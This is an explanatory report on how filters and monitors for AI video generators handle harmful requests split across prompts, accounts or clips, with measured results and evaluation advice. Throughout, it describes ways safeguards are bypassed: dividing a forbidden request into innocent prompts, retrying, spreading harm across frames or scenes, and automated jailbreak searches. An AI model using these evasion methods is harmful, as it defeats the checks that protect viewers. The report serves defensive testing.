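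Another way to shorten a history is to summarise it. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors for AI agents that operate a computer. Detection improved when each interaction was summarised and the summaries were then combined into a report on overall use. The gain was larger on the newer model.

Account reviews tend to happen after the content has been generated. For biological risks, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to check image conversations afterwards, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. A suspension can stop the next attempt, but the user already has the earlier images.

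### Users with several accounts

Someone can also send each part from a different account. The service then has to connect requests by what they ask for.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor that scores each request, groups similar requests from all accounts, and adds up the highest scores in each group. If a group's total is high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of the attacks, with refusals in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0% of the attacks, with refusals in 2.72% of harmless conversations.

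With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, recall was 65.8%, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor at the same rate of wrong refusals. Most services have a much higher ratio of harmless to harmful traffic. Testers also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many wrong blocks, so the researchers changed what each group keeps.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ignored account data altogether in *TwinGate*. They trained a small model to place requests with the same harmful aim close together, even when their wording has little in common. TwinGate blocks a new request that lands close enough to an earlier one. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the split requests, with a false block rate under 0.2%, compared with more than 10% for a monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests.

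In one test, TwinGate's first block came at request 2.65 on average, which would often be too late for a video that needs only two prompts. The method also depends on the prompts containing signs of a shared aim. A prompt for a living room contains none, and a service would receive huge numbers of prompts like it.

In the later paper on unlinkable accounts, Sun and colleagues prove that if users can retry from accounts the service can't connect, no such monitor can combine strong protection with few wrong blocks unless it has further evidence or constraints, such as reliable identity checks.

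### Interruptions, delay and stored data

A sequence check evaluates the video again after every prompt, so the chance of at least one error grows over a session. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable prompts and its errors are independent, it interrupts 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of acceptable ten-prompt sessions.

| False block rate per check | Interrupted sessions of 2 prompts | 10 prompts | 30 prompts |
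|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

A per-prompt check can also block prompts wrongly, but a sequence check can make the problem worse. If the filter misreads an early prompt, that prompt stays in the history and may cause a block at every later step. The user would then have to undo the edit or start again. Because these errors aren't independent, wrong blocks will probably affect fewer sessions than one would estimate from the table, but seriously disrupt those sessions.

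Some published rates are per request and others are per conversation, so they need converting before they can be compared. TwinGate's 0.2% is per request, which would interrupt about 2% of ten-request sessions. The 1.20% for *Peak + Accumulation* is already per conversation. VPA-Guard's rate is 12.8% per request, so a user who made ten harmless edits with marked pictures would have a 75% chance of at least one refusal.

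Delay is a smaller problem. TwinGate answered 99% of requests in under 0.3 seconds, and the monitor for distributed attacks added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic because it rarely called the language model. A text-to-video service can also run a slower check while the clip is being generated.

Storage limits how far back a check can go. TwinGate held 6 million requests on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory before responses slowed sharply. At 1,000 requests a second, that is 100 minutes of traffic. By merging similar requests, TwinGate worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, but an attacker can still wait until old requests are dropped from storage.

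Privacy is also a reason not to keep a long record of prompts. Prompts can reveal a user's health, politics or unreleased film, and a long record of them would be valuable to a thief. A running total reveals much less, but the service can't use it to recognise a living room. It can use a scene description for that, and needs to keep the description only while the user is working on that video. If the user returns with the clip a month later, a model can describe it again from the frames.

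## Checking the video when the text has passed

An output check doesn't depend on how the user divided the request. An indoor firework looks the same in the finished frames whether "living room" and "firework" arrived in one prompt or two. The check applies to the video the model made, so if the model left out the second prompt's content or set the scene in a garden, there is nothing to block. It can also catch gore that the model adds when the user asked only for an ordinary boxing match.

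OpenAI designed Sora 2's output check for requests that got past the input filters. The check included a model OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies. In the tests described earlier, the safeguards caught 95.10% to 99.70% of unsafe outputs, depending on the category, but OpenAI didn't give separate results for videos built up over several prompts.

For those videos, the check must examine the combined result. Suppose a user extends a 30-second clip by 7 seconds and the service checks only the new part. That may be enough for a rule about what a single frame shows, such as a firework in a living room. But if the rule concerns how scenes fit together, as with misleading news footage, this check has the same gap as a per-prompt check, because each part can pass alone.

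### Sampling frames

The output check that needs the least compute scores a few frames of the video with an image classifier and blocks the video if any score is above a threshold. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which presents a model for editing video live, suggests taking frames from the beginning, middle and end. If the classifier flags any of them, the service blocks the video or sends it to a human reviewer.

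A service that checks only a sample of a video's frames can miss harm that appears between them. If it checks *k* of a clip's *N* frames and the harm lasts for *d* frames, the chance of sampling a harmful frame is at most *kd*/*N*. Cao, Guo and colleagues modelled a check that takes 8 frames from a 97-frame clip of about four seconds. Harm lasting five frames, or about a fifth of a second, would have at most a 41% chance of detection. With eight frames from a 30-second clip of 720 frames, even a full second of harm would have at most a 27% chance, so longer videos need larger samples.

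Checking more frames helps only up to a point. In Cao and colleagues' test of live video, viewers were exposed to an average of 14.20 harmful frames when an image checker examined one frame a second, and 9.36 when it examined all sixteen. Some of the remaining exposure occurred because the checker examined each chunk after the viewer had received it. Holding back every chunk until the check had finished still left 7.27 harmful frames, so the checker missed some harmful content even when it examined every frame.

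### When every frame passes

Suppose a clip shows someone on a balcony stepping over the railing. Played backwards, it shows the person climbing back to safety. The two videos contain the same frames, so a check that takes the worst score over all frames gives both the same score.

In the proof by Cao, Guo and colleagues, the classifier scores each frame on its own, and the clip's overall score is the highest of these. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the highest score, so every version of the clip gets the same verdict at any threshold. If the check passes the harmless version, it must pass the harmful one too. They call such a check order-blind. The proof also covers checks that average the scores, or combine information from the frames in any other way that ignores their order.

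It doesn't strictly apply to a check that samples frames, because shuffling changes which frames are sampled. Such a check can pass a clip and block a shuffled version of it, but only because it sampled different frames.

The proof also does not show whether a generator produces harmful videos in which every frame passes. To find out, Cao, Guo and colleagues took 107 generated clips that their harm judge had labeled harmful and the eight-frame check had passed, then scored all 97 frames of each. In 35 of the clips (32.7%), the full check found an unsafe frame that the sample had missed. In the other 72 (67.3%), every frame passed.

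A better image classifier would probably flag some of those 72, especially since the researchers set the threshold using only 30 harmless clips. But when they gave a vision-language model 29 similar clips one frame at a time, it flagged only 24.1% of them.

Even a model made for video can miss the order of the frames. Cao, Guo and colleagues tested X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a text, on 168 real clips of people in motion. Its average score was 0.2429 with the frames in order and 0.2430 with them shuffled.

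### What people make of the same frames

The strongest evidence that order matters comes from a study of 110 people. Cao, Guo and colleagues used 61 clips that the harm judge had labeled harmful but the eight-frame check had passed, plus 64 harmless clips. Each participant saw the clips in only one form and rated how harmful they were from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a rating above 50 as a block.

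| Form | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills from the video | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video played backwards | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| A single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Most of the harm seems to come from the direction of events. People blocked fewer of the shuffled clips, but that might be because shuffling makes a video jerky and hard to follow. They blocked even fewer of the reversed clips, which still move smoothly.

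People got most of the information they needed from eight stills viewed together, but very little from a single still. This is encouraging for services that can't process every frame, because they may gain more from examining a few frames as a sequence than many frames separately.

The 70.6% doesn't show how common such clips are, because most of the 61 came from an automated search for videos of this kind. The instructions also told participants what sort of harm to look for, so a moderator without that hint might block fewer.

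### A detector that uses order

Cao, Guo and colleagues also tested a detector that takes eight frames in order and scores the harm in the whole sequence. They used AUC, the measure from Brown and colleagues' test of account monitors, to assess how well the detector separated the harmful clips from shuffled versions of the same clips. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful clip scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gives 0.50.

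The detector's AUC was 0.74, and the participants' ratings reached 0.84. A check that scores each clip by the worst of all its frames always gets 0.50, which is chance, because shuffling the frames doesn't change the clip's score.

Cao, Guo and colleagues describe this comparison as partly circular. The model they used as the detector was also the judge that had picked out the clips as harmful, so it was likely to score the ordered versions highly. They didn't measure how often the detector would block ordinary videos. A real service would have to distinguish harmful videos from harmless ones, but this test only compared harmful videos with shuffled versions of themselves. The 0.74 shows that frame order contains a usable signal, but not that the detector is ready for use.

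An automated search designed to fool the detector reduced its AUC to 0.52. But the search could only succeed with videos that still looked harmful when shuffled. These had more of the harm in individual frames, where an ordinary image check could detect it. The two checks together held attack success to about 30%, so it makes sense to run both.

Newer models may be better at following events. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) tested six of them on real footage of road and everyday accidents. Each model rated the risk in two five-second windows, one ending shortly before the danger began and the other shortly after. The AUC here is how often the later window got the higher rating. Individual people averaged 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came within 0.06 of that, and the two weakest models were 0.18 below it.

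Some of the models also warned too early. Claude Opus 5.5 warned before the danger began in 57% of clips, compared with 25% for people. Others did not warn soon enough. Spotting an approaching scooter is a different task from applying a content policy, but an output check that mistakes ordinary tension for harm would block a lot of film scenes.

### Harm spread through the whole video

Even a model that tracks events correctly may fail to detect their combined meaning. A video that cuts from a group of people to a swarm of insects can be an insult, though neither scene is insulting by itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, studied videos whose parts, either successive scenes or the picture and the sound, are harmless separately but harmful together. Extending a video one innocent prompt at a time could produce such a video.

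One group of people watched the whole videos and judged 93.75% to 98.13% of the harmful ones to be harmful, depending on the set. Another group saw only the separate parts, in shuffled order, and judged 2.50% to 6.25% to be harmful.

AI models did far worse. Wang and colleagues tested more than 30, and each caught less than 45% of the harmful videos. The table shows how well three of them detected harm spread over successive scenes, first with a general instruction to moderate the video and then with a written list of harm categories with definitions.

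| Model | Caught with a general instruction | Caught with written categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |

The written categories helped two of these models a great deal and added hardly any errors on harmless videos. The test counted an answer only if both the verdict and the explanation were correct, so a service that needs only a verdict might catch more than these figures show. Newer models from the same companies, such as those Vasileva tested, may also do better.

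Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 64 changed the results of three models by at most 1.7 percentage points, and increasing the resolution beyond a moderate level didn't help. The models received the relevant scenes but didn't connect them. Cao and colleagues' text filter had similar trouble with the butcher's shop and the power cut.

Training helped much more. Wang and colleagues trained open models of several sizes on examples that explained how harmless parts combined into something harmful. For the strongest models, this raised the detection rate for harmful videos by more than 60 percentage points without reducing accuracy on harmless ones. The training and test videos came from the same automated process, so the models may partly have learned patterns specific to that process. But they also improved sharply on real videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, so they must have learned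 something more general.

When harm depends on sound, the check has to evaluate the frames and audio together. A service that scans the frames and the transcript separately could pass both, even though the words are insulting when combined with the pictures.

### Checking a live stream

Reading a whole video takes time, and a live viewer doesn't wait. Cao and colleagues built their guard to get most of the benefit of an accurate video model without running it all the time. For each chunk of the stream, it works as follows:

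1. The generator finishes the chunk in compressed form. A small network scores the numbers in one of the generator's middle layers. This takes only 1.8 milliseconds, because the generator has already computed those numbers.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the service turns the chunk into frames and shows it.
3. If the score is higher, the service holds the frames back for about a third of a second while a video language model examines them.
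4. If the video model finds harm, the service stops the stream before the viewer receives that chunk. Otherwise it releases the chunk and continues.

A false alarm from the small network causes a short delay but doesn't interrupt the video. The service can therefore set a low threshold and accept many false alarms, as long as it can handle the extra checks.

The next table compares this guard with other ways of checking the stream, using the same 374 unsafe and 225 everyday prompts as the earlier text-filter test. It reports compute as the number of frames that the compute-intensive detector scores in a harmless 81-frame stream.

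| Defense | Average exposure | Frames scored per harmless stream | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 frames | 0 | 0% |
| Image checker, two frames a second | 12.10 frames | 11.0 | 0.9% |
| Image checker, every frame | 9.36 frames | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 frames | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video model on randomly chosen chunks | 37.20 frames | 4.8 | 0.9% |
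| Guard, then image checker | 8.26 frames | 5.1 | 1.3% |
| Guard, then video model | 2.35 frames | 5.3 | 0.4% |

The guard with the video model uses about a fifteenth of the compute needed to run that model on every chunk, and leaves 1.44 more harmful frames. Checking randomly chosen chunks used nearly the same compute but left far more exposure, so the small network is good at picking which chunks to check. The differences in interruptions are less certain, since 0.4% is one stream out of 225 and 1.8% is four. The harm judge also relied partly on the same video model, which may make that model look better than it is.

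Cao and colleagues first trained the small network to be sensitive to the order of frames, but versions that ignored order did just as well. A chunk lasts three quarters of a second, too short for much to happen. The choice of second detector mattered more. Replacing the video model with an image checker raised exposure from 2.35 to 8.26 frames.

Choosing which chunks to score matters more in longer streams. When the videos were about three times as long, exposure without the guard rose to 134.01 frames. The guard reduced it to 8.78 frames while scoring 6.7 frames of each harmless stream, and to 3.76 when allowed to score 19.7. Choosing chunks at random, while scoring about 6.7 frames of each harmless stream, left exposure at 116.49 frames.

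The guard removed about 77% of exposure to harm that depends on a sequence of actions, compared with 96% when the harm was visible in the frames' appearance. It also did less well on the 509 requests that never name any harm, reducing average exposure from 7.91 frames to 3.26. The image checker reduced it to 2.08 but scored roughly twice as many frames. In the compositional family, where harmless details combine, the guard lowered exposure only from 5.94 frames to 4.13. These requests most resemble a split request, although all their details arrive together. The guard also performed poorly when the prompt changed mid-stream, as described earlier.

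Cao and colleagues had trained the guard on videos whose prompts named the harm. When they retrained it on requests that didn't name the harm, exposure on new requests of that kind fell from 3.89 frames to about 2.7. A provider would therefore need to collect examples of split requests before expecting the guard to handle them well.

A user can also retry a prompt. With up to four attempts at each prompt, total exposure under the guard rose from 2.53 frames to 8.28. Running the video model on every chunk kept total exposure to 2.34 frames. Services that allow unlimited attempts need some limit on each account as well as a check on each stream.

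### Runway's approach to live video

Runway's live system sends frames for review while the viewer is already watching them, and Runway stops the stream if the review finds a problem. McDowell reports that a review takes under half a second on average. Runway's GWM Worlds 2 runs at 24 frames a second, so at that rate a viewer could see up to 12 frames during an average review, and some reviews will take longer.

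To get this speed, Runway uses CoPE-B, a model from Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 3.8 billion at a time. In testing, the borderline requests that got past Runway's input check sometimes produced brief nudity before the stream stopped. McDowell gives no rates for missed content or wrong interruptions, so the system can't be compared directly with Cao and colleagues' guard.

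Runway checks the finished video again before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context. The live viewer has already watched the video by then, but the check still protects people who would have received it later. For a fake news clip, protecting them matters more than the half-second delay, because the person watching live is usually the one who requested the clip.

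### Altering the video during generation

The checks so far determine whether a service shows a video, but a service can also change what the generator makes. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this through cross-attention, the part of a video model that controls how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture.

In a comparison of 128 jailbreak prompts and 128 harmless ones, the cross-attention values of the two groups drifted further apart as generation went on, especially in the model's deeper layers. SafeCA first records the normal range of these values for harmless prompts. When a new prompt produces values outside that range, SafeCA weakens the influence of the words responsible and moves the overall pattern back toward normal. The user still gets a video, ideally without the harmful part. This adds about 0.1 seconds.

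On 280 jailbreak prompts from Miao and colleagues' benchmark, the results were as follows:

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.29% |
| Keyword detection | 45.36% |
| T2VShield | 29.73% |
| SafeCA | 23.93% |

With SafeCA, attacks succeeded about half as often as with keyword detection, but nearly a quarter still worked. SafeCA's lead was smaller on a second set of 300 prompts, where 13.33% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.96% for T2VShield and 19.33% for keyword detection.

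SafeCA also changed harmless videos. On a scale where 1 means a video's frames are identical to those made without the defense, they scored 0.34. Keyword detection scored 1 because it didn't change these videos. A video can score low and still be as good as the one made without the defense, but a director who had fixed the seed to repeat a shot would get a different shot. The harmless prompts in this test were fairly ordinary, so the result doesn't show what SafeCA would do to an unusual but acceptable scene.

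Liang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCA may miss harm that is only implied over a long stretch of video. Split requests are probably difficult for it too. "Someone lights a firework" is an ordinary prompt, so its words should produce normal cross-attention. The living room setting comes from the earlier frames, and SafeCA doesn't compare those with the new prompt.

### Clips joined outside the service

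None of these methods can examine a video that the user puts together at home, because the service has only the separate clips.

Labels that identify where a clip came from can still help. OpenAI attached C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, to Sora 2's videos, put a moving watermark on downloads, and kept internal tools for recognising its own clips. McDowell says that Runway's live videos will carry C2PA information too. If a harmful video appears online, these marks could help a website identify which company's system made the clips in it, and that company could then review the account. But labels on individual clips don't indicate what the clips mean together.

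A website that receives the joined video has the same task that Wang and colleagues gave their models. Without the extra training, none of the models they tested caught more than 40% of the harmful videos among the real ones they collected from social media.

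## Evaluating a filter against split requests

A provider that adds a sequence check will want to know how many harmful videos it prevents and how many acceptable sessions it interrupts. No published experiment answers that for video. A suitable test would go as follows:

1. Choose one of the four ways of combining scenes, such as extending a clip, and treat each whole sequence of prompts as one test case.
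2. For each forbidden video, write the request once as a single prompt and once as a sequence. Then write acceptable sequences that reuse the same parts.
3. Run everything with no filter, with a per-prompt check and with a sequence check.
4. Generate the videos and decide which are harmful.
5. Report harmful videos per sequence and wrong blocks per session, each with an interval, and state how many attempts the test allowed.

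### Building the test cases

For the fireworks rule, the whole version is one prompt in which a family lights a firework in a living room. The divided version is the living-room prompt followed by the firework prompt. The two acceptable pairs for comparison are the living-room prompt with the board-game prompt and the garden prompt with the firework prompt.

Testing the unsplit request shows whether the filter can detect the content. If it can't, splitting isn't the reason it fails on the split version. The harmless paired requests prevent a filter from scoring well by blocking every mention of fireworks, but only if they reuse the parts of the split request word for word.

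The partners can also be used to check the evaluation itself. By the fireworks argument, a per-prompt check with fixed verdicts can stop a divided request only by blocking a prompt that also occurs in a partner. If each divided request has its own two partners, the check must wrongly block at least as many acceptable sequences as it stops divided ones. If it wrongly blocks fewer, either the sequences don't really share their parts or the check uses more than the current prompt.

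Someone has to confirm that each part of a split request is acceptable by itself. For their benchmark of mixed inputs, Jiang and colleagues had three experts assess every input alone and then the complete request, in two rounds, and replaced the cases that failed.

They also ran an experiment in which they kept one harmful input fixed and added more and more harmless ones. One safety model's recall fell from 79% to 60%, and another's from 73% to 56%. A sequence check that reads a long history might similarly miss an openly forbidden last prompt that a per-prompt check would have caught. The test should therefore include sequences with one openly forbidden prompt among several harmless ones. It should also include edits that remove something, such as changing the living room to a garden before the firework, and ordinary sessions as long as those of real users.

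If the provider uses some of the cases to train or adjust a check, all versions of one forbidden video should go in either the training set or the test set, not both. Otherwise the check may catch a divided request in testing because it was trained on the whole version. In the live-video study, Cao and colleagues kept each pair of unsafe prompts in the same set.

The provider should also fix the check's threshold before the test, using many acceptable cases. The 30 that Cao, Guo and colleagues used for their frame check were too few. When they repeatedly resampled those 30, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. Across that range, the unmodified prompt got a harmful clip past the check for between 27% and 62% of harmful action sequences. Their comparison of wordings still held, but the rates depended heavily on which 30 clips they picked.

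### Running the three versions

A text filter that only passes or blocks prompts doesn't change the clips, so a tester can compare several filters by generating every sequence once with no filter and recording what each one would have decided at each prompt. Cao and colleagues used this method for live video. They gave each stream its own fixed seed, so a stopped stream was identical to the unprotected one up to the point where it stopped. When they ran three of the defences during generation, the results matched the predicted ones to the last frame.

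A defence that rewrites prompts changes the clips, so it needs its own set of clips. Outsiders can't switch off a commercial filter, so they can't tell how many of the blocked requests would have produced a harmful video. They can still compare whole, divided and acceptable sequences.

The tester should separately record split requests that pass the filter but that the model fails to carry out, or a weak model will make the safeguards look good. In Ma and colleagues' tests on prompts with starting pictures, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average unsafety score of five models, 17.1, compared with 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX. But it also had the lowest score for matching the prompt, 46.9 against 66.8, so some of its apparent safety came from not making what the user asked for.

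### An invented result

Suppose a provider tests a filter on 200 forbidden videos, each with a whole request, a divided request and two acceptable partners. The provider generates one video per sequence. All the numbers in this table are made up.

| Result | No filter | Per-prompt check | Sequence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole requests blocked, of 200 | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Harmful videos from whole requests | 150 | 6 | 6 |
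| Divided requests blocked, of 200 | 0 | 10 | 150 |
| Harmful videos from divided requests | 80 | 76 | 18 |
| Acceptable sequences blocked, of 400 | 0 | 12 | 24 |

With no filter, splitting the request reduces the number of harmful videos from 150 to 80, because the model often fails to combine the parts. With the per-prompt check, splitting raises the number from 6 to 76. A tester who ran only an open model without safeguards would therefore wrongly conclude that splitting doesn't work. Counting only accepted text would overstate the success of splitting, since 95% of split requests got through but only 38% led to a harmful video.

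The sequence check prevented 58 of the 76 harmful videos that the per-prompt check let through, but it also blocked an additional 12 acceptable sequences. The per-prompt check's results follow the rule about partners, since it stopped 10 split requests and wrongly blocked 12 acceptable sequences.

With 200 cases, the 95% interval for the per-prompt check's 38% runs from about 32% to 45%, and for the sequence check's 9% from about 6% to 14%. That difference is too large to be chance. The difference in wrong blocks is less clear, because the intervals for 12 and 24 out of 400 overlap. But both checks judged the same sequences, so the tester can use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the two checks disagree. If the sequence check wrongly blocked the same 12 sequences as the per-prompt check and 12 others, all 12 disagreements are extra blocks by the sequence check, and the p-value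 is about 0.0005, too low for chance to be a likely explanation.

This test needs many disagreements to detect a difference. When Cao, Guo and colleagues compared the automated search with the unmodified prompt on 123 targets, the disagreements split 18 to 9, and even that two-to-one advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The value of the sequence check also depends on how common split requests are. Suppose they make up one sequence in a thousand and the rates in the table hold. Out of a million sequences, the new check prevents about 290 harmful videos and wrongly blocks about 30,000 additional acceptable sequences, or roughly 100 for each harmful video prevented. The actual number of wrong blocks would probably be lower, since the test deliberately used acceptable sequences that resemble forbidden ones. Only tests on the ordinary sessions can establish how much lower.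 For those, the number to report is the share of sessions with at least one wrong block, because errors add up over a session.

That number needs an interval too. Cao and colleagues' best guard interrupted 0.4% of acceptable live streams, with an interval of 0.08% to 2.47%, so the true rate could be about six times as high.

### Counting repeated attempts

Real users try again, so the test should allow several attempts, and the same number for every version of the request and every check. The test should report both the success rate per video and the share of requests that succeed at least once.

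The results depend heavily on how an evaluation defines success. When Cao and colleagues allowed four attempts, 34.0% of unsafe prompts eventually produced a complete video under their guard, compared with 31.0% when the video model checked every chunk. These rates are close, but users saw more than three times as many harmful frames under the guard. The measure includes harmless videos. With no defence it is 100%, even though more than a fifth of the unprotected videos contained no harm. It also leaves out the harmful frames that users saw before the guard stopped an attempt.

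Four clips from one request are not independent cases, because if the request is easy for the model, all four may be harmful. A tester should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole requests with all their clips, or the intervals will be too narrow.

### Measuring what the text filter adds

If a service has an output check, its text filter may catch only videos that the output check would have caught anyway. To find out, a tester can run both checks on the same results without letting either one block anything. No video company seems to have published such figures, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) includes them for still images. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce disallowed images, used an AI grader to identify the images that broke its rules, and counted how many of those each layer would have caught. It tested a standard mode and a thinking mode,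 in which the model reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
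| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe results, out of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 529 bad images. The image layer alone would have caught 469 of these, so the prompt layer added 60, or 8.8% of all bad images. This reduced the number of bad images missed from 87 to 27, a drop of more than two-thirds.

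Twenty-seven images got past both layers, not many more than the 20 or so expected if the layers' misses had been unrelated. Their misses should overlap less than those of two text filters, because a prompt and a picture give different evidence.

Thinking mode has lower combined recall than standard mode but about the same share of safe results, because that share also depends on how many bad images the model makes. In standard mode, 22.0% of images were bad and both layers missed 3.9% of those, so 0.87% of results were unsafe. In thinking mode, 6.7% were bad and both layers missed 12.5% of those, so 0.84% were unsafe. The thinking model made far fewer bad images because OpenAI trained it to turn a disallowed request into a safe one.

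The bad images that remained were harder to catch, probably because the model had already dealt with the obvious requests. The prompt layer's recall fell much more than the image layer's, which fits that explanation. A filter's recall can therefore drop when the model behind it gets safer, even if the filter hasn't changed, so a provider comparing two text filters should test them on the same model.

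OpenAI reran the same prompts in thinking mode to collect enough bad images, so the 464 aren't all independent. The card doesn't report a false block rate for either layer, so it's unclear how many harmless prompts the prompt layer blocks along with its 60 extra catches. Every bad image came from a single prompt, so the figures measure a text filter in its most favorable case.

To do the same accounting for split requests, evaluators need the results of the per-prompt check, the sequence check and the output check for each sequence. The sequence check adds only the harmful videos that neither of the other checks would have stopped. In the invented example, it prevented 58 harmful videos, but if an output check would have caught 50 of those, it added only 8. It might still be worth running because it avoids generating the other 50.

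OpenAI's September 2026 card for its next image model, ChatGPT Images 2.5, drops this breakdown and reports only the layers combined. For comparison, it lists ChatGPT Images 2.0 as showing unsafe images for 1.64% of prompts, but the April card implies less than 0.9% for either mode of the same model. The test prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed in between, so rates from different cards can't be compared.

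### The Sora figures

In its December 2024 card for the first Sora, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 97.25% at input and 97.59% end to end for nudity and suggestive content, based on about 200 samples. Every sample broke the rules, so "accuracy" here means recall, and OpenAI did not report how often Sora wrongly blocked acceptable requests in this category.

The two figures differ by 0.34 percentage points. That is about 0.7 of a sample out of 200, so the figures can't both cover the same 200 samples. The set may have been somewhat larger, since 8 and 7 misses out of 291 would give exactly these percentages. In any case, the end-to-end result was better by about one sample.

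The input filters had missed only a handful of samples, so Sora's output check had almost nothing left to catch, and its small contribution doesn't show that it was nearly useless. To measure the check's effectiveness, OpenAI would have had to run it on all the videos with the input filters off, as it later did for images. The sample is also too small to justify the precision of the figures. With 195 catches out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%.

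The samples came from early users, outside testers and a language model that wrote extra examples. The card doesn't list how many came from each source. A filter that catches everything a language model writes may do much worse on what determined testers write, and a single percentage doesn't show the difference.

For Sora 2, OpenAI used thousands of prompts from its testers and generated the videos with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The full results by category were:

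| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

This report is better than the first because it gives both kinds of error for each category. Self-harm has the highest recall and also the most wrong blocks, which suggests that OpenAI chose a stricter threshold there. But the card labels all the results "at output" and gives none for the input filters. It also doesn't give the number of cases per category, so outsiders can't calculate confidence intervals, and it doesn't separate single prompts from sequences.

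### Choosing and scoring on the same seeds

A test of split requests involves choices, such as how to divide a request and which first clip to continue from. If the tester makes those choices by looking at the generated videos and then reports the success rate on those same videos, the rate will be too high.

Cao, Guo and colleagues measured this error in their own work. Their automated search tried up to 13 prompts for each target and kept the one that did best. On the seed used for choosing, the search had an attack success rate of 46.7%, compared with 11.7% for the unmodified prompt. On new seeds, the rates were 7.5% and 5.3%. The two pairs aren't perfectly comparable, because the first comes from an earlier run with 60 targets and the second from a run with 123, but the cause of the drop is clear enough. For 32% of targets, one seed gave a successful clip and another didn't, so a search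 that keeps the best of many clips will often choose a prompt that succeeded only because of the seed.

A prompt that succeeds on 7.5% of seeds has up to a 37% chance of at least one success in 6 tries and up to a 64% chance in 13, by the formula given earlier for clips with fresh seeds. Repeated tries alone, rather than an effective search, could therefore explain the apparent 46.7%.

A real user also gets to keep a lucky clip, so 46.7% may be a fair estimate of how often someone succeeds within 13 tries. The mistake is comparing it with a single try of the unmodified prompt. By the same formula, 13 tries of that prompt, at 5.3% each, could succeed up to 51% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the harm is concentrated in certain targets. With four seeds, for instance, the formula gives 19.6% for the unmodified prompt, but the measured rate was 13.8%.

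For split requests, the tester should settle the wording of every sequence using one set of seeds, then generate each sequence again from its first prompt using new seeds. The first clip needs to be regenerated along with the second because the original result may have depended on how the first clip happened to turn out.

### Checking the harm judge

Most of these studies use an AI model as the harm judge, because people can't watch tens of thousands of clips. The judge's mistakes affect every rate in the results table. The live-video audit mentioned earlier was one of the more careful. Cao and colleagues hid the prompts and automatic verdicts from the 50 reviewers and collected at least three opinions on each of the 790 chunks. The sample included 150 chunks the judge had flagged, 150 it had not, and every chunk of 70 complete videos.

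If borderline chunks count as harmful, the judge's precision was 96.1% and its recall was 82.8%. Nearly everything it flagged was harmful, but it missed about one harmful chunk in six. If borderline chunks count as safe, precision drops to 81.4% and recall rises to 87.1%. The judge flagged 38.1% of all chunks in the main comparison. Multiplying that figure by precision and dividing by recall gives a true share of harmful chunks of about 44% under the first definition and 36% under the second. The definition of harm affected the estimate at least as much as the judge's mistakes did, so a tester needs a written policy before the audit starts.

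The study also relabeled every chunk with a second, unrelated safety model. That model flagged only 22.0% of the chunks, and average exposure with no defence fell from 46.25 frames to 28.84. But the five defences stayed in the same order, so rankings can stay the same under a poor judge even when absolute rates change.

An audit has to include videos that the judge called harmless, or it can't find harmful ones that the judge missed. In the human study by Cao, Guo and colleagues, people confirmed 87% of the videos that the judge had called harmful, and the researchers used that result to lower one attack success rate from 32.7% to 28.5%. The harmful clips in the study were all ones the judge had flagged, so the correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful videos the judge missed. The true rate could be above or below 28.5%.

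With the right audit, a tester can correct the judged rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines a standard formula for this, which works as well for harmful videos as for the exam answers in that paper:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

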